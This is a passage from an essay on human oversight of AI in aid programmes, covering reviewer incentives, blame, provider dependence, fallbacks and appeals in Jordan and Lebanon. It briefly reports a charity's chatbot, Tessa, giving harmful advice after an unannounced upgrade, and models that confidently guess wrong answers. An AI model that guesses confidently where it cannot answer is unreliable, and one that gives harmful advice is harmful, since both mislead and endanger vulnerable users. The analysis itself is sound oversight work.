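If a reviewer wrongly overrides the system, the mistake is clearly hers, but if she accepts a wrong output, she can say she followed the system, as everyone else did. Sterz and colleagues hypothesize that people who must file a report after each override may let a wrong output stand if they don't expect to have a good explanation. A small calculation shows how strong this effect could be.

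Suppose a reviewer in the cash programme thinks there is a 70% chance that a family still qualifies for aid. She should override the recommendation to stop payments, because 70% is far above the 25% threshold worked out earlier. That threshold assumes that a wrongful stop does three times as much harm as a needless payment.

Her own risks look different. The donor's auditors check half of all overrides, and a reviewer who kept an unqualified family on the list receives a reprimand, which she rates as a harm to herself of 10. When a reviewer wrongly accepts a stop, the mistake seldom comes to light, because the families rarely complain. She thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will trace such a mistake to her, and she would then get only a mild rebuke, which she rates as a harm of 2.

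| Her mistake | Chance that someone finds it | Cost to her if they do | Expected cost per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a correct stop | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| Accepting a wrongful stop | 5% | 2 | 0.1 |

If there is a 30% chance that the stop is correct, her expected penalty is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for overriding it and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for accepting it. If she wants to protect herself, she accepts a recommendation she believes is probably wrong.

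More generally, let *p* be the probability that the stop is wrong, *A* her expected cost from a wrong acceptance, *O* her expected cost from a wrong override and *F* the effort of filling in the form. A purely self-protective reviewer overrides only if

*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *O* + *F*

Even if the form takes no effort, she has to be more than 98% sure (5 ÷ 5.1) that the stop is wrong before she refuses it. If she weighs the effort at more than 0.1, she accepts the stop even when she is certain it is wrong.

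Few reviewers are this selfish, and many would accept a reprimand to keep a family fed. But the incentive can do damage even if it sways only some of them. If the reviewers acted on 20% of the errors they recognised instead of 80%, they would correct 54 wrongful stops instead of 216.

The agency can change these incentives by checking acceptances as well as overrides. If the consequences for the reviewer were three times as severe after a wrongly accepted stop as after a wrong override, and the form took almost no effort, her threshold would fall to 25%, the same as the one based on harm. If wrong overrides had no consequences, a self-protective reviewer would override at the slightest doubt, so it would be better to protect only those overrides for which she gave an honest reason based on what she knew at the time.

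Fear of blame probably does not fully explain low override rates. A police officer who raises a woman's risk level uses up colleagues' time, but one who leaves it low may be blamed if her husband kills her. That should encourage officers to raise the level, but they seldom did. Staff shortages and workload probably contributed, and the tendency to stick with the first number one sees may have too. Officers may also have expected the score to shield them from blame, since Eticas found it unclear who was responsible for the final level.

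### Taking the blame for a system

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame when it fails, even if they had limited control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and of those who built and managed it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

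One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the staff inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Two weeks later, a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident "primarily on human error". Yet the plant's managers had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

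Elish accepts that the staff's actions made the accident worse, but objects to an account that blames only them. Elish chose well-known accidents to illustrate the pattern, so they can't show how common it is. But the same pattern could easily occur in aid work. If a journalist discovered the 1,284 wrongful stops that remain after the review, the agency could produce a named reviewer and a time stamp for each one, but the record would probably not mention that each reviewer had 126 seconds per file.

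Before anything goes wrong, the same reviewers can also make a system look safer than it is. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) coin the title of *Humanwashing* by analogy with "greenwashing", in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. Humanwashing means using phrases such as "human in the loop" to present a system in the best light without explaining what the human does. The phrase can mislead partly because it has two meanings. A colleague who is "kept in the loop" receives information and usually doesn't have to act, while a person in a control loop gives instructions that change what a machine does. An agency could say that a reviewer is in the loop when she only receives a copy of each decision, and donors might assume that she controls the outcome.

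Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human has and what evidence there is of it. If there is no evident effect, they consider the claim of human oversight likely to be humanwashing. Their paper argues for this view but has no new data on how often humanwashing happens. The test may also wrongly flag real oversight, because a careful reviewer of a very accurate system would rarely change anything. It works better as a demand for evidence, which the agency could supply by planting errors for reviewers to catch or by visiting households. If an agency advertises human review but refuses to run such checks, its donors have good reason to doubt the claim.

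### When is the reviewer really responsible?

According to Sterz and colleagues, moral responsibility has the same requirements as effective oversight, except that it doesn't require fitting intentions. If they are right, blaming a reviewer for an error she couldn't have prevented and advertising her as a safeguard both wrongly assume that she could prevent such errors. To blame her, an agency has to show that she could have changed the decision, knew enough to do so and was in a fit state to act. If it can't show this, its oversight was also ineffective.

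This fits Three Mile Island well. The staff had causal power, since they could shut off the pumps, but the control room gave them misleading information. They caused part of the damage without being fully responsible for it.

The self-protective reviewer is a harder case. She is alert, believes that the recommendation is probably wrong and can prevent the error. Sterz and colleagues don't treat an option as a pseudo-option merely because it is unattractive, so an override that earns a reprimand is still a real option. She is therefore morally responsible for the wrongful stop, even though the agency created the incentive to accept it. That seems fair if she only wanted to avoid an awkward conversation, but harsh if she would have lost the job that supports her own children. Her responsibility doesn't cancel the agency's, because several people can be responsible for the same outcome, and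 the conditions don't settle how much blame each deserves.

A reviewer may also be responsible for her signature but not for the error. If she knows she can't check a file in 126 seconds, it isn't her fault that she misses a mistake in it. But if she signs a statement that she has checked the file when she could have refused, she helps the agency make a false claim.

### When each party holds part of the control

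In the earlier example, clerks in one camp entered the family name first, and the model matched 600 households with the wrong salary records. Suppose a field officer knows about the name order but never sees the list of stops. Headquarters can halt the stops but doesn't know about the name order. The provider can correct the matching but has never heard of the camp.

On Sterz and colleagues' account, none of the three seems responsible for the wrongful stops, because none had both the knowledge and the power to prevent them. Under their definition, people can share responsibility only if each meets all the conditions. The definition doesn't cover group responsibility, although they say that others could adapt it to do so.

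Some responsibility remains, because each party had some control over whether the others got the information they needed. Headquarters decided who would see the list and could have sent the camp's part to the field officer before the stops took effect. An agency that works in several countries should expect names to cause problems, so headquarters is responsible for having kept the knowledge and the power apart. The field officer shares the responsibility if she heard that families were losing aid and had someone to tell, but kept quiet. The provider shares it if it knew that the matching depended on the order of names and didn't warn the agency.

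Headquarters usually bears the largest share of the blame, because it designed the process and could have brought the others together. Its share shrinks if the provider controls the system so tightly that headquarters can't inspect or pause it. Legal liability is separate and may fall on someone else or on nobody.

### Does naming a responsible person help?

The Humanitarian Leadership Academy recommends naming a person who is accountable for the outcome of every AI-informed decision. It argues that if nobody is accountable for a decision, nobody will catch the error. The hiring case that Gaube and colleagues studied, which had a shared oversight role, supports this recommendation. Sterz and colleagues expect that people who feel accountable may pay more attention and try harder to understand a case, but they warn that accountability can cause stress and discourage overrides.

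Whether naming someone improves her decisions depends on what she has to answer for. If putting her name on each file doubles the penalty she faces for both kinds of mistake, the ratio between the penalties stays the same, so in the example above she would still need to be about 98% sure before overriding a stop. She might read the files more carefully, but she would be just as reluctant to act on what she found. Naming her makes her more willing to override only if it raises the penalty for a wrong acceptance proportionally more than the penalty for a wrong override, or if the effort of filling in the form was holding her back. The agency therefore has to look for wrongful stops among the recommendations she accepted.

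She also needs the time, information and power to make the decision well, and her managers should judge her on what she could have known when she made it. When she can't check a file properly, she should be able to say so and have the stop put on hold. Without that option, the agency can record her name on every file without the files being checked any more carefully.

In the cash programme, a reviewer can answer for whether she looked at the evidence and gave an honest reason. Other people should be accountable for the decisions she didn't make. The manager who allowed 126 seconds per file should answer for that limit, and whoever decided to end aid to households that nobody had properly checked should answer for that decision.

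## What changes when the operator depends on a single provider

In the invented cash programme, the manager can answer for the limit of 126 seconds per file because she set it, but she has much less control over the system itself. One provider runs both the model that recommends stopping aid and the platform that pays the 90,000 households the model did not flag. If the provider changes the model overnight or won't explain how it works, even reviewers with enough time and a supportive manager may be unable to correct the model's mistakes.

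An operator can depend on its provider in four ways, each of which weakens a different power of oversight:

| Dependence for | What the provider controls | What the operator can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Knowledge of how the system reaches its outputs | Find out why an output is wrong |
| Stability | Changes to the model | Rely on earlier tests and on what its reviewers have learned |
| Continuity | Whether the service keeps running | Keep working if the service ends |
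| Exit | The data, skills and payment channels the operator needs | Replace a system it no longer trusts |

These kinds of dependence don't always occur together. An agency that runs a freely available model on its own computers decides when to change it, but may still be unable to explain its outputs. An agency that rents a model to translate interviews could probably switch to a competitor within days, but it can't stop the provider from changing the model in the meantime.

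### When only the provider can see how the system works

Suppose families from one camp report that their aid has stopped. A reviewer opens their files and finds the same reason in each, "low need because of household income", although none of the families has an income. As in the earlier example, clerks in this camp entered the family name first, and the model matched people with the wrong salary records. The reviewer can reverse the stops she finds, but only the provider can see how the matching works, so she can't tell which other families are affected.

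The agency could ask an outside expert to examine the system, unless its contract forbids this. In *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI*, Coppi (2026) reports on 70 interviews for the digital rights organisation Access Now. Even staff of influential agencies felt uneasy about risks from later updates, often because of contract terms and non-disclosure agreements. Several experts described vetting technology partners as a box-checking exercise in which each party trusted the other to have assessed the risks, and nobody was responsible for confirming that an assessment existed.

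WFP has faced questions of this kind since February 2019, when it announced a partnership with Palantir, a US data analytics company that also works for the US military and immigration enforcement. Privacy International's *World Food Programme signs Palantir to provide data analytics* gives the partnership's value as $45 million over five years. DOTS, WFP's supply chain management system, runs on Palantir's software. One of the partnership's aims was to flag "potential misuse". Responsible Data's *Open Letter to WFP re: Palantir Agreement* (2019) objected that Palantir would probably reuse models from its work for other clients, and that nobody could know what biases those models contained. The signatories' claim about reuse was an assumption based on Palantir's past practice.

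WFP replied that it kept full control of its data. More recently, one of its directors, Jean-Martin Bauer, told a UN committee that no beneficiary data passes through the Palantir software. Global Digital Justice Forum's *Drop Palantir* (2026), an open letter from campaigners, disputes this because WFP's own reporting lists DOTS among the applications that its beneficiary platform uses for "data reconciliation". The matter remains unsettled because an agency can reconcile totals without names and the contract isn't public. Even if WFP is right, its defence concerns privacy, and an agency can control all the data that goes into a model without knowing why the model flags one delivery and not another.

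Sometimes the provider doesn't know about a model's flaws either. Coppi describes tests by the security company CrowdStrike of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model that anyone can download. When the researchers told the model that it was writing code for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% of the code had severe security flaws, almost one and a half times the normal rate. They think this was an unintended effect of training the model to comply with Chinese law. An on-screen explanation would not have revealed the problem, but outsiders could find it because they could run the model as often as they liked. For an aid agency, the right to test a model on cases it chooses may be more useful than a description of how the model works.

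Inspection is hardest when the provider is also the operator. Google's Android system detects earthquakes through the motion sensors in people's phones and sends alerts directly to the public. When a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck Türkiye in February 2023, the system badly underestimated it. Google told the BBC in 2025 that it had sent only 469 of its most urgent alerts, although about ten million people could have received one. Half a million others got a weaker alert meant for light shaking. No reviewer could have corrected the estimate in the seconds available, so useful oversight would have meant testing the system beforehand and investigating promptly afterwards. Google investigated and improved its algorithm. But no separate operator had both the data and a duty to check Google's account, and more than two years passed before the public learned how few urgent alerts had gone out.

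### When the model changes without the operator's consent

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, discovered that its chatbot had changed. The chatbot, Tessa, was supplied by the company Cass and had given answers written in advance. According to Coppi, Cass added generative AI during a system upgrade without telling the charity, and Tessa began to give potentially harmful advice. The charity shut it down. Cass maintained that the contract allowed the upgrade, but the charity's leaders said they "did not and would not have approved" it. Researchers had tested the earlier version, but their results could not be used to judge the new one.

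Coppi finds that AI often enters aid organisations through updates and add-ons to software they already have. An organisation can also buy or license an AI tool, develop one itself, or have staff who use one without permission. Formal procurement covers purchases, licences and part of what an organisation develops, but not an update that arrives with a notice to click. An organisation can refuse the update to keep its system stable, but the provider may then end the service and leave it without a system.

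The Irish Department of Justice acquired Microsoft's Copilot as part of a larger contract for customer service software, so the chatbot never went through a separate procurement process. The department said it had tested Copilot internally with questions from its customer service team. When outside experts repeated the test, most of the answers were wrong or misleading. *Uncovering the Humanitarian and Nonprofit Sector's AI Governance Crisis* (Nhando, 2026) reports that in December 2023, Dropbox switched on a setting for some paying customers that allowed it to send the content of their files to OpenAI when they used its AI features. Dropbox left the setting off in the EU, the UK and Canada, where data protection law made such a default harder to defend, but many aid agencies work in countries without that protection.

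Interviews can't establish how common hidden AI is, and Access Now campaigns on these issues. Some of Coppi's interviewees, who had experience of buying software, said they came across products falsely labelled as AI more often than products with hidden AI. Still, a single unannounced change to an important system can make earlier tests worthless for oversight.

Models that seem equally capable can behave very differently on questions they can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses on such questions instead of declining to answer. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the others come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The last column applies each rate to 1,000 questions that the model can't answer correctly.

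| Model and effort setting | Share of these questions on which it guesses | Wrong answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% | 590 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | 500 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | 110 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 40 |

The table doesn't rank the models by overall accuracy, because a model with broader knowledge will face fewer questions it can't answer. But suppose a provider replaced the model behind a chatbot for refugees with one that guesses more. The old model often declined to answer, and a member of staff took over. The new one gives a confident but wrong answer about where to renew a residence permit, and staff have to notice the error. Their job is now harder, and they may not know that anything has changed. The difference between Google's two models shows that this can happen without a change of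 provider.

The 77% pass rate in the IRC's chatbot test applies only to the models and instructions tested, so the IRC would have to repeat at least part of the test after each change to either.

Even an update that makes a model more accurate can leave more errors uncorrected. In the cash programme, 600 of the 1,500 wrongful stops come from the camp with the reversed names. Suppose one reviewer knows about the names and recognises all 600, and the team recognises 20% of the other 900, or 180. If the agency corrects every error they recognise, 720 remain. An update then fixes the name problem but introduces 300 new errors elsewhere, so the total falls to 1,200. The reviewer's knowledge of the camp no longer helps, and the team recognises only 20% of the errors, or 240. That leaves 960 families wrongly without aid, 240 more than before the update.

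### When the service ends

A government can also end a service that operators depend on. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government set up in 1985, warns aid agencies where hunger is likely to become severe. It went offline in January 2025 after the government ordered a halt to foreign aid work, and it returned only in part around the middle of the year. FEWS NET relies mainly on human analysts, but agencies that rely on an AI forecast could lose it in the same way, through a political decision unrelated to the forecast's quality. Other bodies continued to publish famine analyses, though some of them had drawn on FEWS NET's work.

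Governments can also cut off the data a system needs. *The 'Humanitarian Halo' When Tech Sells One Stack for Aid and War* (Patel and Bennett, 2026) describes how the US government temporarily blocked Ukraine's access to satellite images from the company Maxar on a government platform in March 2025. An agency that uses AI to find collapsed buildings depends on images like these. Without them, it would have nothing to analyse, even if it had the software on its own computers and a good contract with the software's supplier.

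A cyberattack can have the same effect. In January 2022, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) discovered a breach that had begun more than two months earlier. Attackers had got in through an unpatched flaw in a tool from the software company Zoho. They exposed data on more than 515,000 people, including prisoners and families separated by conflict. The attack also forced a service for reuniting families offline, although the ICRC had no dispute with its supplier and nobody had ended a contract. Nhando notes that the supplier had passed every standard review.

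### When data, skills and payments tie the operator in

An operator can usually cancel its contract, but to manage without the provider it needs its data in a form that another system can read, staff who know how to do the work themselves, and a way to pay people in the meantime. In the cash programme, the agency could cancel tomorrow, but the records of who received what are in the provider's format, and the two employees who used to run payments from a spreadsheet left three years ago.

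One of the main concerns in the campaigners' letter to WFP is how it would exit its partnership with Palantir. The letter quotes a leaked internal audit from August 2025, which found no "clearly defined exit strategy". By then, DOTS supported most of WFP's logistics and supply chain. According to the Global Digital Justice Forum, WFP renewed the contract for five years in July 2026, but *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks* (Kimery, 2026) described the renewal as still in preparation on 10 August. *Organisationer uppmanar WFP att bryta med Palantir* (Global Bar Magazine, 2026) reports that more than 130 organisations called on WFP in December to end the contract.

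A renewal could mean that WFP was satisfied or that it was unable to leave. Without an exit plan, outsiders can't tell which, and WFP's own managers may not be able to either. Dependence can also spread to other organisations. Privacy International's *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership* reports a warning that WFP's partners might find their data in Palantir's software without having given informed consent.

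Some customers do decide to leave a provider. France's domestic intelligence agency plans to stop working with Palantir, according to The Standard's *French spies drop AI giant Palantir over US overreliance fears*. An intelligence service has far more money and technical staff than most aid agencies, so its decision is weak evidence of what they could afford.

An operator may also want to leave because the provider has changed. The IRC announced a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024 to improve learning for children in crises. In 2025 OpenAI completed its conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It also won a US defence contract worth $200 million and formed a partnership with Anduril, which makes military drones. In early 2026 it made another deal to supply the US military with AI. Nhando argues that the IRC "inherited" these changes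 rather than choosing them. That is only partly fair, because OpenAI had moved to a "capped-profit" model in 2019, and Coppi thinks the warning signs were visible well before 2026. Still, an agency that vets a provider only once, before signing, has no procedure for noticing such changes or deciding how to respond.

A provider's military ties matter in aid work because people in a war have to judge who is on whose side. A mother may not tell a chatbot where her family is hiding if she believes its maker works for an army. The IRC is less tied to OpenAI than many agencies because it also tested models from Anthropic and Google for its chatbot, and it owns the software that connects the models to its vetted sources. But Coppi lists Anthropic and Google, along with xAI and Scale AI, among the firms that have signed Pentagon contracts. An agency that wants a leading model from a company without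 military customers may have few options.

### Can the agency afford to press stop?

Suppose all 1,500 wrongful stops have taken effect, and the provider needs 12 weeks to correct the model. If the agency waits, each household loses 12 weeks of aid, for a total of 18,000 *household-weeks*.

The contract allows the agency to switch the system off at any time, but doing so stops payments to 90,000 other households until the agency's *fallback* is running. A fallback is an operator's way to keep working without the AI system, in this case by sending payment lists to local banks. This example assumes that the fallback also restores aid to the 1,500 households.

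If the fallback takes a week to set up, switching off costs 90,000 household-weeks, five times as much as leaving the fault in place. If it takes one day, the cost is 90,000 ÷ 7, or about 12,900 household-weeks, and switching off is the better choice. The two options do equal harm when the fallback takes 18,000 ÷ 90,000 = 0.2 weeks, or 1.4 days. In general,

longest acceptable delay = duration of the fault × households wrongly cut off ÷ households the platform pays

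The more people a platform pays correctly, the less time the agency has to replace it. If the platform paid only 9,000 other households and made the same 1,500 mistakes, the agency could take two weeks to do so.

The calculation counts a late payment as equally harmful as a lost one. If the 90,000 households get their money a week late but in full, that week probably does less harm than a week in the middle of three months without aid. If it does a fifth as much harm, the longest acceptable delay rises from 1.4 days to seven. An outage just after payday may also delay nobody's money. The simplest fallback is to pay everyone on last month's list, but that would also restore payments to the 8,500 households that no longer qualify, a cost the calculation leaves out.

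A fallback that exists only in a document may also deter a manager from switching off a faulty system. Suppose payments under the plan should arrive within a day, but nobody has tried it. If the chance that they take a week is above about 7%, switching off does more harm on average than leaving the fault in place. A manager can hardly be 93% sure of a plan that depends on bank contacts she has never called. She may see the error, have full authority to stop the system and reasonably decide to leave it running.

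A right to stop the system therefore exists in name only unless the operator has rehearsed a fallback. The 1,500 families stay without aid, just as they would if the agency had no such right. Sterz and colleagues might still say that the manager has causal power, since they hold that an unattractive option can still be real. But the right to stop the system can't protect anyone if she would be wrong to use it.

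The agency could avoid most of this problem by having separate switches for the model and the payments, so that it could suspend the model's recommendations and keep paying people through the platform. Some systems are easier to stop because they do only one job. After a breach on 14 May 2026, WFP shut down the application that people in Gaza used to register themselves for aid, The Record reported. Closing a registration system can keep new families from getting help, but it doesn't have to interrupt deliveries to those already on the list.

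### What one strong provider offers

A large provider can be safer than several small ones because it can afford security staff who look for attacks at night and repair flaws within hours. Each additional supplier also gives attackers another way in, as the ICRC's experience with a single unpatched tool suggests. Some of the experts Coppi interviewed don't expect large agencies to escape their dependence on big technology companies soon, and advise them to concentrate on securing the systems they already have. But one successful attack on a shared provider can affect every programme that uses it.

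Support matters most in an emergency, when an agency can't wait for several suppliers to agree on whose software is at fault. Matak, writing for WFP, credits the Palantir partnership with an "instrumental role" in delivering more aid when the pandemic disrupted transport. This is WFP's own account, but having data on food, ships and roads in one place plausibly helps staff find another route when a border closes.

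Price also matters when an operator considers leaving its provider. When WFP announced the partnership, it was helping about 90 million people in some 80 countries and buying three million tonnes of food a year. It argued that at that scale even small gains in efficiency could lead to "dramatic savings", and said the pilot had already saved $30 million. Money saved on logistics can buy food, so critics who want WFP to leave should consider how leaving would affect the people it feeds. Most of the reported $45 million value of the 2019 agreement also came from free services, which can be a good deal for years but still make it expensive to leave later.

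These are strong arguments for using one provider, but the operator still needs to be able to leave it. Aid agencies have long accepted a similar principle. Patel and Bennett point to the Oslo Guidelines, which advise UN humanitarian agencies to avoid depending on military resources. An agency may borrow an army's helicopters after a flood, but it should be able to keep working if the army takes them back.

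### Ways to reduce the dependence, and their costs

**Staying on one version.** Many providers let customers keep using a particular model version for a limited time, so the agency can test the next version before switching. In the cash programme, it could run both versions on the same register and have reviewers check the households where the results differ. This takes staff time at every update. The old version also keeps its known faults, and the provider eventually withdraws it. Nhando wants contracts to require advance notice of important changes, and wants new AI features to stay off until the customer switches them on. Such terms cost little, but a small charity may lack the bargaining power to get them.

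If an agency runs a downloadable model on its own computers, nobody else can change or withdraw the model. Coppi thinks aid organisations can best reduce risk by developing their own systems with open-source software and trusted outside help. The Lebanese Red Cross, for example, has an AI assistant for staff security that works offline. But the agency has to pay for computers and for people who can maintain and protect them, which is beyond most organisations in the short to medium term. Coppi mentions joint projects in which building a tool cost about as much as buying one, but warns that this comparison leaves out organisations that could never have hired the staff.

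Agencies can share some of these costs. The UN's computing centre now offers UN agencies hosting and a safe environment for testing AI. Agencies that use it depend on a shared institution instead of a company. The institution's aims are closer to their own, but it can also run out of money. DEEP, a platform that aid organisations pioneered during the 2015 Nepal earthquake to analyse crisis information, closed in 2025 for lack of funding.

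A second provider can keep payments going if the first fails, as long as the two don't rely on the same cloud company or phone network. For this purpose, it doesn't matter much whether their models make the same mistakes. The agency has to pay for both providers, keep their records consistent and trust two companies with people's data.

Depending on a single provider matters a great deal if the agency wants the second model to check the first. Suppose the second model repeats 15% of the first one's errors, whatever their cause. It would miss 225 of the 1,500 wrongful stops and flag the other 1,275. But in an earlier example, 900 of these errors came from outdated register entries. A second model that reads the same register will repeat all 900, plus 15% of the other 600, so it will miss 990 and flag only 510. If it also wrongly disputes 15% of the 8,500 correct stops, the reviewers will face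 1,785 disagreements but have time to phone only 700 families. Switching providers may not help, because models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text. Giving one model fresh survey data could find more errors than adding a second model that reads the same register.

Every few months, the agency could practise leaving the provider by paying 2,000 households in one district without its platform. Staff would export the records, check that they are readable and send the payment lists to the banks. They would record how long the first and last payments took and how many families they couldn't reach. Patel and Bennett call for exit strategies based on common data standards and the capacity to move to another system. A drill shows whether the agency has either. It can't fully show whether the fallback would work for everyone, since a bank that handles 2,000 payments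 in a morning may need a week for 90,000. The agency also has to get the banks' agreement in advance and occasionally run the drill with many more households.

Money spent on the drills could otherwise go to families. Cutting the fallback time from a week to a day saves about 77,100 household-weeks each time the platform goes down, whether because of an attack, a dispute or the agency's own decision to stop it. If that happens once in ten years, the saving averages about 7,700 household-weeks a year, equal to a year's aid for roughly 150 households. If a week of late aid does only a fifth as much harm as a week of lost aid, the saving is equivalent to a year's aid for about 30 households. On these assumptions, the drills are worth funding if they cost less per year than that amount of aid. This estimate leaves out the added benefit of the agency being able to stop the platform for more faults.

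## Whether affected people can contest a decision

An agency that has rehearsed a fallback can switch off a faulty system, but it first has to find out that the system is faulty. In the invented cash programme, the 1,500 families who still qualify but lose their aid are often the first to know that something is wrong. A father knows that he lost his job in March, but the model's data may not include this and the reviewer may not know it. His knowledge protects his family only if he can tell someone who is able to restore the payments.

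To *contest* a decision is to ask someone who can change it to examine it again. Feedback is different because it doesn't oblige the agency to review a person's case. If a mother tells a hotline that the registration form is confusing, the agency may improve the form next year, but it owes her no answer about her own case. Consent is also different because people give it beforehand, usually for the use of their data. Ticking a consent box at registration gives a family no way to object if the model later matches it with the wrong salary record. *AI for humanitarian action*, an article that draws on expert consultations, points out that people in a crisis often can't give meaningful consent, because they must hand over their data to receive essential services. Vinck and Pham add that people can't make a real choice about later uses that are hard to foresee, such as commercial processing.

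### From a stopped payment to a remedy

To get a wrong decision corrected, a person must learn that it was made, learn that software shaped it, get the reasons for it, safely reach a channel for contesting it, find someone with the power to change the outcome, and get the remedy while it still helps.

The evidence on most of these steps is unusually good for Takaful, a cash programme that Jordan's National Aid Fund runs with World Bank support. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) draws on 70 interviews about Takaful and similar support. Takaful serves Jordanian citizens, most of whom have papers and a settled home. Displaced people will usually find the same steps harder.

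**Learning of the decision.** Several people told Human Rights Watch that their payments had stopped and they never found out why. The World Bank replied that the fund was looking for ways to warn people before their payments ended. But warnings don't always reach people. After a flood, for example, people may have lost the phone a text message is sent to or left the village where a notice is posted.

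**Learning that software shaped the decision.** David Kaye, a former UN expert on freedom of expression, called individual notice of such systems "almost inherently unavailable" (quoted in *AI for humanitarian action*). An aid project can involve a donor, a ministry, several contractors and a software company, so the staff who answer questions may not know that software played a part. McElhinney and colleagues want people to have a guaranteed right to know that an AI system is influencing a decision about them and that there is a way to challenge it. This knowledge can change how a person argues. A mother who thinks a clerk misjudged her will describe her hardship, but if she knows that a computer confused her husband with another man, she will bring his identity card. Still, people can probably do without this step more easily than the others, because a specific reason for the decision would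 tell them the same thing.

**Getting the reasons.** Takaful texts rejected applicants that they are "not among the poorest". They can't dispute that without knowing what it is based on. "Our records show that you own a car" would be more useful, for instance to a man who had transferred his car to someone else 15 days earlier. According to a World Bank fact sheet, applicants can see their score and the reasons for their exclusion. Yet one woman told Human Rights Watch that the fund had rejected her appeal without explaining why. The fund may have improved its notices since then, or the reasons applicants can see may be as vague as the text message.

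People may be unable to contest a decision because they don't know how to complain or can't do so safely. In a 2020 survey by the National Aid Fund and UNICEF, 75% of Takaful applicants didn't know that they could complain about the registration process. A later external evaluation of the fund's complaints system (National Aid Fund, 2022) included a survey of 485 people who already received aid, which left out those with most reason to appeal. Among those who had never used the call centre, 78% had not heard of it, while its staff seemed to believe that "100% of our beneficiaries know about us". Calls cost money, and about a fifth of callers never reached an operator. Some people feared that they would miss out on aid if they phoned instead of seeing an official. In a camp, the complaints desk may also be next to the guards a woman wants to complain about.

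One man whose Takaful payments had stopped travelled to an office about 90 minutes from his home to appeal. He found dozens of people ahead of him and gave up.

**Finding someone with the power to change the outcome.** People who got through to the fund's call centre mostly liked it, and 97% of them said it had helped them receive aid. But 75% of callers had questions about eligibility and only 5% had a complaint, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the centre handles disputes. Operators sometimes sent callers back to their local branch. The ticket system recorded when staff opened and closed a complaint but not how they resolved it. The fund told Human Rights Watch that it responded to 98% of grievances, but an agency could truthfully report such a figure without knowing how many decisions it had changed.

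A successful appeal can come too late to help, since back pay that arrives in October can't feed a child in July. Deadlines can also expire before a person understands what went wrong. One Takaful applicant learned that the fund had rejected him because its employee couldn't find his house for a home visit. When he phoned the fund, someone told him it was "too late" to appeal. A fleeing family may be travelling for the whole appeal period.

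### Wrong data and wrong rules in Jordan

Takaful selects households in two stages. The fund first uses data from 37 government agencies to check whether an applicant meets basic conditions, such as living below the poverty line. It then ranks the remaining households with a formula that combines 57 weighted indicators, including housing, illness, cars and electricity use, and pays the poorest until all places are taken. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places. It is unclear whether the formula uses machine learning, because the fund wouldn't disclose the full list of indicators or their weights, which it called "constantly changing".

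The fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022 and attributed them to tighter eligibility rules. Human Rights Watch calculates that this would be 934 appeals for each of the 107 employees assigned to Takaful. That is fewer than five per working day, which would be manageable if these employees did not also have to run the programme. The call centre had 13 operators for almost 30,000 calls a month.

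More staff would help only when the data is wrong under the fund's own rules. According to the World Bank fact sheet, applicants can complain if they think their data is incorrect, and the fund then checks and corrects it. This should help the man who no longer owned a car, but not the woman whose appeal failed without explanation. She had an Egyptian husband and four children, and Jordanian law rarely lets women pass on their citizenship. The formula counts only Jordanian family members, so it treated her family of six as one person. The fund's data was correct under that rule, so she needed someone to change the rule.

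Ten other applicants told Human Rights Watch that they had entered false figures themselves, overstating their income or understating their expenses, because the online form rejected applications in which expenses exceeded income. The fund replied that expenses could exceed income by about 20%, and that it had introduced the limit because many applicants reported high expenses and no income. Anyone who appeals against a decision based on such false figures has to admit to having entered them.

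The fund also replied that no single indicator excludes a household, except owning a car less than five years old or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars (about $4,200). The World Bank called Takaful one of the most redistributive and cost-effective anti-poverty programmes in Jordan. That may well be true, but a programme can reduce poverty on average and still wrongly reject some families.

The Bank considers it an advantage that the platform "eliminates human decision" in calculating the score. A formula does prevent clerks from favouring relatives, though nine people told Human Rights Watch they suspected favouritism even with the formula in place. But if nobody uses judgement in the scoring, home visits and appeals have to catch mistakes that a reviewer might have noticed.

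The World Bank still called the programme a "shining example" in *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024). According to *Support to Resilient and Sustainable Social Protection Program in Jordan* (Ministry of Planning, 2026), it supports more than 190,000 poor families and covers over 60% of the most vulnerable. But in a 2025 survey, only 16% of the poorest tenth of Jordanian households, ranked by wealth, received social assistance, according to *Does Social Protection in Jordan Ensure Coverage for Vulnerable Groups?* (Alhawarin and Selwaness, 2026). The survey's questions probably missed Takaful, so the true share is likely higher, but these figures don't show how many of the poorest the programme leaves out. The country's strategy for 2025 to 2033 keeps a national welfare formula. Ammon News reported that the government also planned to launch a new social registry by June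 2026 and was working on interim arrangements for complaints.

### Lebanon's formula and its grievance process

In Lebanon, aid agencies used a formula to choose which Syrian refugee families would receive cash. UNHCR describes an econometric model built on an annual survey of refugees. The agency applied this model to its own records to predict each family's spending, and ranked the families by that prediction. The formula was fixed and did not learn from each new case. Two families with the same recorded characteristics got the same prediction, even if one had just borrowed money for an operation.

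The cash programme paid families $175 a month and at one stage reached about 60,000 households a year, according to the Economic Research Forum. UNHCR reserved some of the places for a grievance process, which it called an "alternative inclusion pathway". In doing so, the agency accepted in advance that the formula would miss some families.

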